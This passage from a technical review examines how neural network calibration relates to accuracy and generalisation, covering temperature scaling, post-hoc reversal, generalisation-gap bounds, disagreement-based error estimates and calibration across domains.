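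Nonlinear methods are more flexible. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a recalibration function preserves the top-k predictions for every k exactly when it preserves the order of the classes on each input. It uses a small neural network to learn functions that meet this condition.

Guo and colleagues' results show that the other methods can greatly reduce accuracy. Histogram binning replaces each class's score with the frequency of that class among held-out cases with similar scores. On the bird dataset, it cut ECE from 9.19% to 4.34% but raised test error from 22.54% to 55.02%. For the ResNet on CIFAR-100, matrix scaling raised ECE to 25.49% and test error to 38.77%. It overfitted because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 validation images. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, rarely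 changed the error by more than half a percentage point.

Binning on the bird dataset would look like a success if only ECE were reported. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that even trivial recalibration methods can look state of the art when judged only by calibration metrics.

In a two-class problem, a recalibration method can change predicted labels while preserving the ranking of cases. *Platt scaling* multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, and the added number can move cases across the decision threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) describes a similar recalibration of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It improved calibration and left the ranking of patients unchanged, but at the threshold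 used, the recalibrated model detected more of the malignant tumours and wrongly flagged more of the benign ones.

Preserving labels does not guarantee the best probabilities either. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) adds penalties to matrix scaling to limit overfitting. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, and the penalised version ranked first on average for problems with three or more classes, ahead of temperature scaling. Binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

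### Choosing when to stop training

If engineers can repair calibration after training, they have little reason to base the stopping point on it. The usual practice, early stopping, keeps the version of the network with the lowest loss on validation data. That loss includes both calibration error and refinement error. Berta and colleagues tracked the two separately while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Calibration error reached its minimum while refinement error was still falling, and the total loss was lowest at an epoch where neither was at its minimum. They had turned off weight decay in this run to make the effect easier to see.

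Their alternative is to fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss after scaling. They tested it with two networks on three image datasets, using weight decay and training each network ten times. The table compares stopping on the ordinary log loss with stopping on the scaled loss. All results are averages on test data after a final round of temperature scaling.

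| Network and dataset | Log loss: ordinary | Log loss: scaled | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 | 78.4% | 78.5% |
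| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Log loss improved most clearly on CIFAR-100, by about 3%, although accuracy there hardly changed. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the two rules gave almost the same results. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, stopping on the Brier score or on plain accuracy worked about as well as stopping on the scaled loss, so much of the benefit there came from not using the raw log loss.

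Berta and colleagues also tested 196 tabular datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 rows each. They trained two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. The advantage became clear at about 10,000 rows, when the validation set had 1,600. Results on smaller datasets were noisy, and they warn that the method can overfit a small validation set. On the larger datasets, using raw log loss to decide when to stop ended training earliest on average, while using accuracy ended it late. They also prove that the two minima can differ in a simplified model with Gaussian data.

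*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) extends the idea to training, splitting it into two stages. The first stage trains most of the network to separate the classes. The second freezes those layers and trains only a final linear layer, with an added penalty for miscalibration. Unlike temperature scaling, this second stage can change the predicted labels.

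Temperature scaling helps little after some training procedures. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) studies ensembles, groups of networks whose predictions are combined. When the decision to stop training was based on the whole ensemble's performance, temperature scaling afterwards brought no significant or consistent improvement.

### Rankings that reverse after recalibration

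As with epochs, the model with the lower loss before recalibration may have the higher loss afterwards. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and found it across training epochs, model sizes and learning-rate schedules.

In the noisy setting in *Propagate, Then Sharpen*, the paper's new graph classifier had a worse log loss than an older method called APPNP (3.09 against 2.11). After temperature scaling, the new method was slightly better (1.69 against 1.75). It had been better at telling the classes apart even before scaling, but overconfidence had raised its log loss.

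Ranjan and colleagues found the effect strongest when many training labels were wrong. In one of their datasets, human annotators had labelled the CIFAR-10 photographs and got about 40% of the labels wrong. A network that memorises a wrong label becomes confidently wrong about similar test images, which raises its log loss. It may still be learning from the correct labels, so its test error can fall at the same time. After temperature scaling, log loss and test error again followed the same trend, and the best temperature rose as training went on.

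Temperature scaling alone can reverse rankings by loss but not by error, because it doesn't change which answer a network gives. Ranjan and colleagues reversed rankings by error by combining several networks into an ensemble or averaging one network's weights over successive epochs. On the noisiest labels, a single network's error was lowest at about epoch 5, while the error of an ensemble of weight-averaged networks was lowest at about epoch 60. On a dataset of satellite images, choosing the epoch by the combined system's performance cut that system's test error from 37.95% to 34.93%. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, choosing the epoch this way made almost no difference.

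Only the reversals under temperature scaling support the claim that calibration and accuracy are separate. Ensembles and weight averaging change the predictions themselves, so they can improve both at once.

### Separable does not mean unrelated

The argument proves that an engineer can change a network's calibration without changing its accuracy. The two could still be related in networks that haven't been adjusted after training, and Guo and colleagues' own results suggest that they are. Apart from LeNet, they trained four networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On each dataset, the two most accurate of the four were also the two best calibrated before scaling, though four networks are too few to establish a rule. The ResNet-110 had an error of 6% and an ECE of 5% on CIFAR-10, and an error of 28% and an ECE of 17% on the harder CIFAR-100.

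Berta and colleagues, citing Carrell and colleagues, suggest that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly becomes confident enough to match its accuracy on that data. If it is less accurate on new data, it is overconfident there. For example, a network that is 99% confident in every answer has an ECE of 4% if it is right 95% of the time on test data, and 27% if it is right 72% of the time. In this account, miscalibration results partly from the generalisation gap.

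Temperature scaling corrects miscalibration using labelled data from outside the training set, which show how often the network is wrong on new cases. Its success therefore doesn't show that the original miscalibration was unrelated to generalisation. The proof also applies only to a network whose weights are fixed, so it does not cover calibration penalties added during training.

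## The case that models which generalise well are also well calibrated

An engineer can change a network's calibration without changing its accuracy, but the two may still be correlated in networks that nobody has recalibrated. Researchers have claimed that more accurate models tend to be better calibrated, which is true of some groups of models and false of others. They have also claimed that a model with a small generalisation gap, meaning a test error close to its training error, is well calibrated on test data. The evidence for this second claim is better, though most of it comes from small images. Neither claim implies that improving a model's calibration would make it more accurate.

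### Image models that are both accurate and well calibrated

Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that newer, more accurate networks were worse calibrated than older ones. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested whether that was still true of the leading image classifiers. They measured the accuracy and ECE of 180 models on ImageNet and several altered versions of it.

"Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Minderer et al., 2021) found that the trend towards poor calibration had not continued. Two of the best-calibrated families were also among the most accurate. These were the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies an architecture designed for language to images, and MLP-Mixer, which is built entirely from simple fully connected layers. Neither relies on convolutions, the sliding filters used in ResNets. Both did better than AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and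 the networks that Guo and colleagues had tested. BiT, a family of ResNets trained on very large datasets, was also accurate and fairly well calibrated.

Within most model families, however, the larger models were more accurate but had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE). Under distribution shift caused by blur, pixelation or compression artefacts, the larger models in most families were both more accurate and better calibrated. More accurate models also tended to be better calibrated on harder natural datasets, such as drawings and sculptures of the ImageNet classes.

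Better accuracy did not always bring better calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More images consistently made the models more accurate. After temperature scaling, the ECE of one small model hardly changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185), while a larger model's rose from 0.0272 to 0.0311 and then fell to 0.0236. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated. Since neither size nor the amount of training data explained the differences between model families, Minderer and colleagues suggested that architecture was a major cause.

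The trend within families is less certain than the contrast between them, because it depends on how ECE is estimated. Among the BiT models, ECE after temperature scaling was nearly linear in the error rate, but whether it rose or fell with error depended on the number of bins. ECE estimates are biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of bins and tends to be larger for less accurate models. The families compared in much the same way when Minderer and colleagues used log loss and Brier score instead, after removing the part of each that the error rate predicted.

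They also asked which model to choose when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. They tested this on selective classification, where the system can decline to answer a case for a fixed penalty. One BiT model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower than another's, but an ECE 0.9 points higher. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty as long as the system declined no more than 70% of cases.

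The study is evidence against a general rule that accurate networks are badly calibrated, but it covers only image models from 2021 and earlier, so it doesn't show how well calibrated current systems are.

### Splitting test ECE into two parts

Carrell and colleagues proposed a more general explanation of when networks are calibrated. They start from an inequality that holds for any model:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

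They then make two claims about neural networks trained with log loss:

training ECE ≈ 0

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

If both claims hold, test ECE is at most about as large as the generalisation gap. For example, a network with 2% training error and 7% test error should have a test ECE of at most about 5%.

Only the inequality at the start is a theorem. Carrell and colleagues present the two claims as patterns they observed in "most" settings. They say that neither is true universally and leave their exact scope as an open question.

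A short calculation shows why the bound on test ECE should often hold. Suppose that a network is calibrated on its training data, so that its average confidence there equals its training accuracy. Suppose also that it is overconfident in every bin on the test data, but no more confident on average than it was on the training data. When every bin is overconfident, ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy. Then

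test ECE = test confidence − test accuracy ≤ training confidence − test accuracy = training accuracy − test accuracy

The last expression is the generalisation gap. The calculation can fail if the network is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, or if it is more confident on new data than on its training data.

### One training run in detail

Carrell and colleagues tested the claims on CIFAR-5m, a collection of about six million small synthetic images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and another network labelled them. Most experiments used only images of cars and trucks. In the main experiment, they trained a small ViT on 10,000 images for 100 epochs, without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

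They took snapshots of the network at three points:

- **Batch 608.** Test error was still above 20%, but the network was well calibrated, with an ECE below 0.05 on both training and test images.
- **Batch 992.** Test error had fallen further, but test ECE had started to rise. The network now put most of its predictions at a confidence of 0.9 or more.
- **Batch 4032.** Training error and training ECE were close to zero, and test ECE had risen almost to the level of the test error.

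Between batches 608 and 992, the network became more accurate on new images but worse calibrated on them. Guo and colleagues had seen a similar divergence between log loss and test error. If generalising well means having a low test error, this stretch of training is a counterexample to the claim that networks which generalise well are well calibrated. It fits the claim about the gap between training and test error, because training error was falling faster than test error and so the gap was growing.

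Carrell and colleagues found clearer evidence by varying the amount of training data. They trained eight networks on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and each could fit its training set almost perfectly. The networks' ECE rose almost linearly with their test error. They compared these with a network that saw fresh images throughout training and so could not memorise any. Its generalisation gap stayed near zero, and its ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 even when its test error was high during training. High test error alone therefore did not cause poor calibration, since test ECE was high only when a network did much worse on new images than on its training images.

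The bound also held throughout training for other architectures, including ResNets, MLP-Mixers and AlexNet. A version with ten classes and 25,000 training images showed the same trends. Carrell and colleagues suggest that anything that narrows the generalisation gap, such as more data, heavier augmentation or a smaller model, should also improve calibration. Their experiments support this for the amount of data but did not include augmentation.

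### Why test ECE approaches test error

Test ECE ended close to test error in the main run because the network had fitted its training images almost perfectly. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, training can keep lowering the log loss by making the logits larger. The loss has no minimum, so the network's confidence approaches 1 on every image, including test images, and its test ECE approaches its test error.

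Its test ECE then equals its test error, as it does when the temperature approaches zero. Because its training error is zero, the generalisation gap also equals the test error, and test ECE is as large as the bound allows. Real networks do not reach this limit. Carrell and colleagues mention finite training time and the effect of binning among the possible reasons that their network did not. Weight decay also makes the limit harder to reach, because extreme logits require large weights.

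Networks with zero training error provide weak evidence for the bound. For them, the bound requires only that test ECE be no larger than test error, which is automatically true of a network that is overconfident in every bin, because confidence cannot exceed 1. The bound can be tested earlier in training, or on networks that never fit their training data completely, because it is a real constraint in those cases.

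### Low ECE does not imply low error

Under the bound, a small generalisation gap implies a low test ECE if training ECE is near zero, but a low test ECE does not imply a small gap or a low error. At batch 608 in the main run, for example, the network had an ECE below 0.05 but an error rate above 20%. Temperature scaling can also bring the test ECE of a badly overfitted network close to zero without narrowing the gap.

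A small generalisation gap does not imply a low test error either. Suppose one network has a training error of 0% and a test error of 5%, and another has a training error of 30% and a test error of 31%. The bound limits the first network's ECE to 5% and the second's to about 1%, even though the second makes about six times as many mistakes on the test set.

This argument therefore gives reason to expect better calibration when a network's generalisation gap narrows, but it doesn't support any inference from a lower ECE to accuracy on new data.

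### A guarantee for stable training

*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that stable training methods produce models that behave alike on training and test data, on average, and that this extends to calibration. The proof covers only stable methods, where replacing one training example barely changes the probability of ending up with any particular model.

Differential privacy provides this kind of stability. It is a technique for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset, typically by adding noise during training, and a number ε sets how strict the protection is. In its simplest form, the proof limits the average difference between training and test data, for any quantity that lies between 0 and 1, to

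(exp(ε) − 1) / (exp(ε) + 1)

The limit is 0.05 when ε is 0.1 but 0.46 when ε is 1, which allows a very large difference. The guarantee is useful only for strict privacy settings, and ordinary training doesn't provide it. It also doesn't ensure that the network is calibrated on its training data.

### Thousands of small networks

Minderer and colleagues compared finished models that differed in many ways at once. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger and more uniform collection of 39,234 designs for small convolutional networks, taken from a public library. Of these designs, 6,466 differ in how their layers connect and 32,768 in the width of their layers. The library holds a version of each design trained on each of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a low-resolution version of ImageNet), for a total of 117,702 networks.

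Among the designs that differ in their connections, accuracy and calibration rose together on CIFAR-10 for networks with an accuracy above 90%, but not across the whole set. Rankings gave the same result, with accuracy and ECE strongly related among the 1,000 most accurate networks but not among the top 4,000.

Arithmetic accounts for part of this. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its ECE can't exceed its error rate. That means an ECE of at most 10% at 90% accuracy and 6% at 94%. Carrell and colleagues' explanation may account for more. A network that reaches 94% on test images has probably fitted its training images almost completely, so the gap between its training and test error is close to its test error, and accuracy and calibration improve together. A weak design may do badly on both sets of images, and so have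 a small gap and little overconfidence despite its many mistakes.

Network size had no consistent effect on calibration. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few increases in size and then improved. On the low-resolution ImageNet, it got worse as networks grew, with ECE rising from about 3% for the narrowest to about 8% for the widest. The designs that were best calibrated on one dataset were often not the best on another. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, those with better ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 tended to rank slightly worse on ImageNet. Calibration therefore doesn't appear to be a fixed property of an architecture, which limits what we can conclude from the good results of ViT and MLP-Mixer on ImageNet.

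Tao and colleagues also found almost no relation between networks' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling. A link between accuracy and ECE in unadjusted networks may therefore not hold once those networks are recalibrated.

### Medical images and the choice of calibration method

The relationship can also depend on the calibration method. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that classify medical images by matching them with short text descriptions, using nine datasets of retinal photographs, tissue samples and chest X-rays. For each combination of model and calibration method, they calculated the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets. A negative correlation means that ECE was lower on the datasets where accuracy was higher.

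The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was often negative for temperature scaling and for two training methods, MDCA and MBLS. It was consistently positive for a method the benchmark labels ECCV_Penalty, so the more accurate results with that method were worse calibrated. Sharifdeen and colleagues conclude that there is no universal trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

The individual correlations are weak evidence because each uses very few datasets. There were four datasets of retinal photographs, three of tissue samples and two of chest X-rays. A correlation calculated from two points is always 1 or −1, unless the points are level. These correlations also compare datasets instead of models, so a negative value may mean only that a model was less overconfident on easier images.

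A comparison of methods for adapting one model to retinal photographs avoids that problem. The method with the lowest accuracy, about 66%, also had the highest ECE, about 23%. But one method with about 72% accuracy had an ECE of 11.5%, while three others with broadly similar accuracy had ECEs between 3.5% and 4.8%.

Good calibration on one hospital's data was also a poor predictor of good calibration elsewhere. In 30 comparisons, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the calibration methods by ECE on the original data and again on data from other sources. The average rank correlation was −0.06, and none of the 30 comparisons showed a statistically significant positive correlation.

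### Estimating test error from disagreement

Calibration is also connected with predicting test error. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice, with a different random starting point or a different order of training examples, and counted how often the two copies gave different answers on new images. The rate of disagreement was close to the test error. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so this method could be used to estimate a network's accuracy on unlabelled data.

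Two networks with the same error rate can disagree more or less often than they err. If each is wrong on 10% of images in a two-class problem, they disagree on none when their mistakes fall on the same images, and on 20% when their mistakes never coincide. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal noticed in 2020 that networks trained on separate datasets disagree about as often as they err. Jiang and colleagues found that this was roughly true even of networks trained on the same data, and proved that the match between disagreement and error follows from calibration.

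The proof is short for two classes, 0 and 1. Suppose we train the network many times. For each image, let q be the share of runs that predict 0. We then group the images by q.

1. Pick two runs at random. They disagree on an image in this group if one answers 0 and the other 1, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. Treat q as the probability that the whole collection of runs, called an ensemble, gives to class 0. If the ensemble is calibrated, a share q of the images in the group really do belong to class 0.
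3. Pick one run at random. On the images that belong to class 0, it is wrong with probability 1 − q. On the others, which make up a share 1 − q of the group, it is wrong with probability q. Its expected error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Disagreement and expected error are equal in every group, so they are equal overall. In a group where q is 0.8, both are 0.32. The expected error is for a single run picked at random. A majority vote of all the runs would answer 0 for every image in this group and be wrong only 20% of the time.

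The equality holds for groups of images but not for individual ones. In the example, a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.2 on an image of class 0 and 0.8 on an image of class 1, while two runs disagree with probability 0.32 on either image.

For more classes, Jiang and colleagues use a calibration error that pools all the classes. At each level of probability, it compares that probability with how often the classes that received it were correct. They prove that the average disagreement and the average test error can't differ by more than this calibration error. They checked the result with ResNets trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and estimated the calibration error from ensembles of 100:

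| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Difference | Pooled calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 points | 0.044 |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 points | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 points | 0.098 |
| Order of training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 points | 0.101 |

The better-calibrated ensembles had disagreement rates closer to their test error, as the theorem suggests. The bound was loose, since the pooled calibration error was three to four times the actual difference in every row.

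The two-class case also shows what happens when calibration fails. If the share of the group that belongs to class 0 is c instead of q, then

expected error − disagreement = (c − q)(1 − 2q)

Suppose 90% of runs answer 0 for a group of images, but only 80% of those images belong to class 0. The ensemble is overconfident, and its expected error is 0.26 while the disagreement is only 0.18. Overconfidence therefore makes disagreement underestimate error. The difference between error and disagreement can be positive in some groups and negative in others, and these differences may cancel, so equal overall error and disagreement don't prove that an ensemble is calibrated.

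Under the theorem, calibration makes an ensemble's expected error predictable from its disagreement, but that error can still be large. For example, if q is 0.5 for every image and half the images belong to each class, the ensemble is calibrated, and its disagreement and expected error are both 50%.

### The objection that the argument is circular

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theorem is less useful in practice than it seems. The disagreement rate is a good estimate of error only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Checking that requires labels for the new data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly.

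Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the published version of their paper, and Kirsch and Gal report that Jiang's group added the caveat after reading a draft of the objection. The group replies that people may be able to assume calibration when the new data come from the same source as the training data. The method therefore has no guarantee under distribution shift, where estimating error without labels would be most useful.

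Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration is stable enough to assume. They trained an ensemble of 25 large ResNets on CIFAR-10 and evaluated it on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same classes. They first measured calibration on the images where the networks agreed most, then gradually added images with more disagreement. Every measure of calibration error rose as these images were added, on both datasets, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. The guarantee depends on calibration, so it is weakest on the images where the networks disagree, which are also those where a user has most reason to doubt the prediction.

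They also give a simpler proof that makes the theorem look less surprising. Suppose a model gives an image the probabilities pₖ, and picks its answer at random according to them. If those probabilities were true, the answer would be wrong with probability

1 − Σₖ pₖ²

This is also the probability that two answers picked in the same way would differ. The disagreement rate is therefore the error that the model's own probabilities predict, and by the theorem, a calibrated model predicts its average error correctly. The same holds even without an ensemble, for a single network with calibrated softmax probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues had also remarked.

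The objection weakens the explanation, but the observation still holds. In Kirsch and Gal's own experiment, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the difference between the two levelled off even as calibration got worse. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement roughly matched error for many shifts between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the exceptions were the shifts from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs. They also found that a single pair of networks gave a good estimate of error, even though an ensemble of two is very badly calibrated, with a pooled calibration error above 0.4. Something other than measured calibration seems to contribute to the match, and neither paper identifies it.

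### Calibration on training data as a predictor

If calibration and generalisation go together, a network's calibration on its training data might help predict how much accuracy it will lose on new data. Nakai and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings, such as learning rate and weight decay. They calculated ECE and four related measures on the training data, then checked whether networks with higher calibration error also had larger gaps between their training accuracy and their accuracy on clean test images, on corrupted images, and on short sequences of slightly perturbed images.

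Their score compares networks that differ in only one setting. It is 1 if calibration error and the gap always rank the networks in the same order, −1 if they always rank them in opposite orders, and 0 if there is no relationship. These are the average scores for the five calibration measures:

| Network | Clean test images | Corrupted images | Perturbed sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | −0.005 | 0.044 | 0.153 |
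| ResNetV2-32 | 0.062 | 0.092 | 0.135 |
| Network in Network | −0.016 | 0.355 | 0.362 |

On clean images, calibration error on the training data barely predicts the generalisation gap. This doesn't contradict Carrell and colleagues, whose bound concerns calibration on test data. If training ECE is close to zero for nearly every network, as they claim, the small remaining differences can carry little information about anything else.

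The scores for corrupted and perturbed images are higher, but they are substantial only for Network in Network, a 2013 architecture. If there are no ties, a score of 0.355 means the measure puts about 68% of pairs in the right order, while SimpleCNN's 0.044 means 52%, barely better than guessing. Even for Network in Network, how reliable the measures were depended on which setting varied. On corrupted images, many measures, including those outside the calibration family, did little better than chance when the networks differed in learning rate. The calibration measures were more reliable when the networks differed in weight decay.

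Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to choose one network from a set of candidates, with the aim of finding the smallest gap on corrupted or perturbed images. They scored each choice from 0 for the best candidate to 1 for the worst:

| Basis for the choice | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best sharpness measure | 0.132 |
| Accuracy on held-out clean images | 0.178 |
| Log loss on training images | 0.195 |
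| ECE on training images | 0.206 |
| Random choice | 0.394 |

Nakai and colleagues found that choosing networks by expected calibration error (ECE) was much better than choosing at random, but no better than using accuracy or log loss. When they removed the part of ECE that training loss and training error could predict, its score worsened to 0.307. Much of ECE's value therefore seems to have come from reflecting how closely each network had fitted its training data. That conclusion is tentative, because they had limited the candidates to networks with very low training loss, and the comparison between the adjusted calibration measures and training loss reversed when they lifted the limit.

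All these scores concern the size of the gap, and the network with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate. Of the two invented networks in the opening section, network B has the smaller gap, but network A classifies more of the corrupted images correctly.

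## The case that training for calibration improves generalisation

Training a network to be calibrated might make it more accurate because, unlike temperature scaling, it can change the network's answers. Wald and colleagues give the strongest theoretical reason to expect this, which applies to models calibrated in several domains at once. Other training methods, including label smoothing and sharpness-aware minimisation, have improved both calibration and accuracy in some experiments. However, most of these methods also regularise the network, which could raise its accuracy regardless of their effect on calibration.

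### One meaning for each score

When a score of 0.9 corresponds to different illness rates in two hospitals, as in the opening section's example, Wald and colleagues suspect that the model relies on something that differs between the hospitals. Suppose the model diagnoses lung cancer. Smoking causes the disease and the disease causes visible signs in an X-ray, and both links are the same in every hospital. The marks that technicians put on X-rays may also be associated with cancer, but that association depends on local habits. Wald and colleagues call a link that changes between domains a spurious correlation. A model that uses the marks will tend to give scores that correspond to different cancer rates in different hospitals.

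If each score corresponds to the same rate of illness in every training domain, replacing each score with that rate calibrates the model in all of them without raising its Brier score in any. Conversely, if a model is calibrated in every domain, each score must correspond to the same rate in all of them.

That guarantee covers only the training domains and mixtures of them. To say something about new domains, Wald and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple kind of data. Every feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on whether the patient is ill. Some features behave the same way in every domain. The others, d of them, are spurious, with a centre and spread that vary by domain. The classifier is linear, meaning that it adds up the features with fixed weights and converts the sum into a probability. The theorem says that if such a classifier is calibrated in each of k domains, and

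k > 2d

then its weights on all the spurious features are zero. The only exceptions are special arrangements of domains that have probability zero if the domains vary freely.

A small case shows how the proof works. Let y be 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, in equal numbers. The stable feature has mean y and variance 1 in every hospital. The spurious feature has mean μy and variance v, which differ between hospitals. If the classifier adds the stable feature to w times the spurious one, a patient whose sum is s has log-odds of illness (the logarithm of the chance of being ill divided by the chance of being healthy) equal to

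2s × (1 + wμ) / (1 + w²v)

The classifier turns s into the same probability everywhere, so it can be calibrated in every hospital only if the fraction is the same in every hospital. Here is what a sum of 1 means in four hospitals if the classifier uses the spurious feature with w = 1:

| Hospital | μ | v | True chance of illness when s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 82% |
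| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
| D | −2 | 1 | 27% |

No single probability is right for both A and B, so checking calibration in those two hospitals would reveal that the classifier uses the spurious feature. Checking A and C would not, because the same probability is right for both. Two domains are therefore not enough to rule out one spurious feature, and the theorem requires at least three. Relying on the feature is dangerous in hospital D, where its correlation with disease is reversed and most patients with a high score are healthy. With w = 0, the correct probability is 88% in all four hospitals.

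The condition on k is hard to meet. A model with a thousand spurious features would need more than two thousand training domains, and a benchmark with four training hospitals has enough domains to rule out only one such feature. The theorem also assumes exact calibration and unlimited data. Wald and colleagues prove a similar result for predicting a number instead of a class, but that also covers only linear models. They describe the theory as motivation for their methods rather than a full justification.

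Even where the theorem holds, if every hospital has the same illness rate, a model that predicts that rate for every patient is calibrated in all of them. Multi-domain calibration can stop a model from using unstable information, but something else has to make it use stable information.

### Three ways to calibrate across domains

The simplest method changes only how an engineer chooses between finished models. The engineer sets a minimum accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, recalibrates every candidate, and picks the model with the lowest average ECE across those domains from those that meet the minimum. Without recalibration, a model could be rejected because its scores are badly scaled, even though a given score may correspond to the same probability of being correct in every domain.

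A second method adjusts the scores of an already trained model using isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing function from scores to probabilities that gives the lowest Brier score. Fitting it to data pooled from all the domains can leave every individual domain miscalibrated, so Wald and colleagues also fit a robust version that minimises the highest Brier score among the domains.

The third method, CLOvE (Calibration Loss Over Environments), adds a calibration penalty to the training loss. It uses a measure that Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2018, called the maximum mean calibration error or MMCE. For m predictions with confidence rᵢ, and with cᵢ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty in each domain is

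(1/m²) Σᵢⱼ (cᵢ − rᵢ)(cⱼ − rⱼ) k(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The function k is 1 when two confidences are equal and falls towards zero as the difference between them grows. If predictions with similar confidence are mostly overconfident, their errors have the same sign and the products of those errors add up to a large penalty, but the products cancel if overconfident and underconfident errors balance at each level of confidence. Like binning, k groups predictions with similar confidence, but it is smooth enough for gradient-based training.

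CLOvE sums the penalties from all the domains. The total is zero only for a calibrated model, so Wald and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule. It isn't one in the usual sense, because an uninformative constant forecast can bring it to zero. CLOvE therefore has to be used with the ordinary loss, which rewards accuracy.

### Results on new domains

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour is spuriously correlated with the label. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In one version, a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time because some labels are randomly wrong. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. A model that relies on colour is therefore more accurate in training than one that relies on shape, but fails in the test domain.

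Wald and colleagues trained 300 small networks on Colored MNIST by three methods. Choosing the network with the highest accuracy in the training domains gave 85.4% accuracy there and 11.0% in the test domain. Choosing the one with the lowest average ECE, with the minimum accuracy set just below 75%, gave 65.0% in the test domain. Across the networks, average ECE in the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy in the test domain. This is strong evidence that average ECE can detect a spurious correlation when only one feature is spurious and the training domains reveal it. However, a network that ignores colour must lose about ten points of accuracy in the training domains.

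In another version, the digit's shape predicted the label correctly 95% of the time. CLOvE had difficulty finding the classifier that ignores colour in this version, because the networks misread digits about as often as the labels were wrong.

WILDS is a collection of more realistic tests. The table shows accuracy for networks that started from ordinary training, averaged over four runs:

| Test | Original | Pooled isotonic regression | Robust isotonic regression | CLOvE |
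|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Toxic online comments, average over groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

CLOvE gave the highest accuracy in all three rows. The hospital result is less certain because the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points between runs. Results also depended on how the network was first trained. For toxic comments, pooled isotonic regression improved a network first trained by invariant risk minimisation from 40.6% to 69.0%, while CLOvE reached 68.5%. On a fourth test, predicting wealth from satellite images, robust isotonic regression raised the correlation between predicted and actual wealth only from 0.832 to 0.834 for an ordinarily trained network.

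### How much of the gain came from calibration

Isotonic regression doesn't change the network's weights, so the gains in those columns came from recalibration, which can move cases across the decision threshold. For toxic comments, recalibration accounts for 13 of the 17 points between the original network and CLOvE. Calibration did improve accuracy here, but pooled isotonic regression ignores the domains, so these gains don't support the argument about spurious correlations.

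Comparing the pooled and robust versions tests that argument better, because both use the same network and data. Across the three starting methods, the robust version added 2 to 4 points on satellite images and less than 1 point on tissue images. On toxic comments, it added about 2 points with two of the methods and nothing with the third. Calibrating by domain therefore seems to help somewhat, though several of these differences are within the variation between runs.

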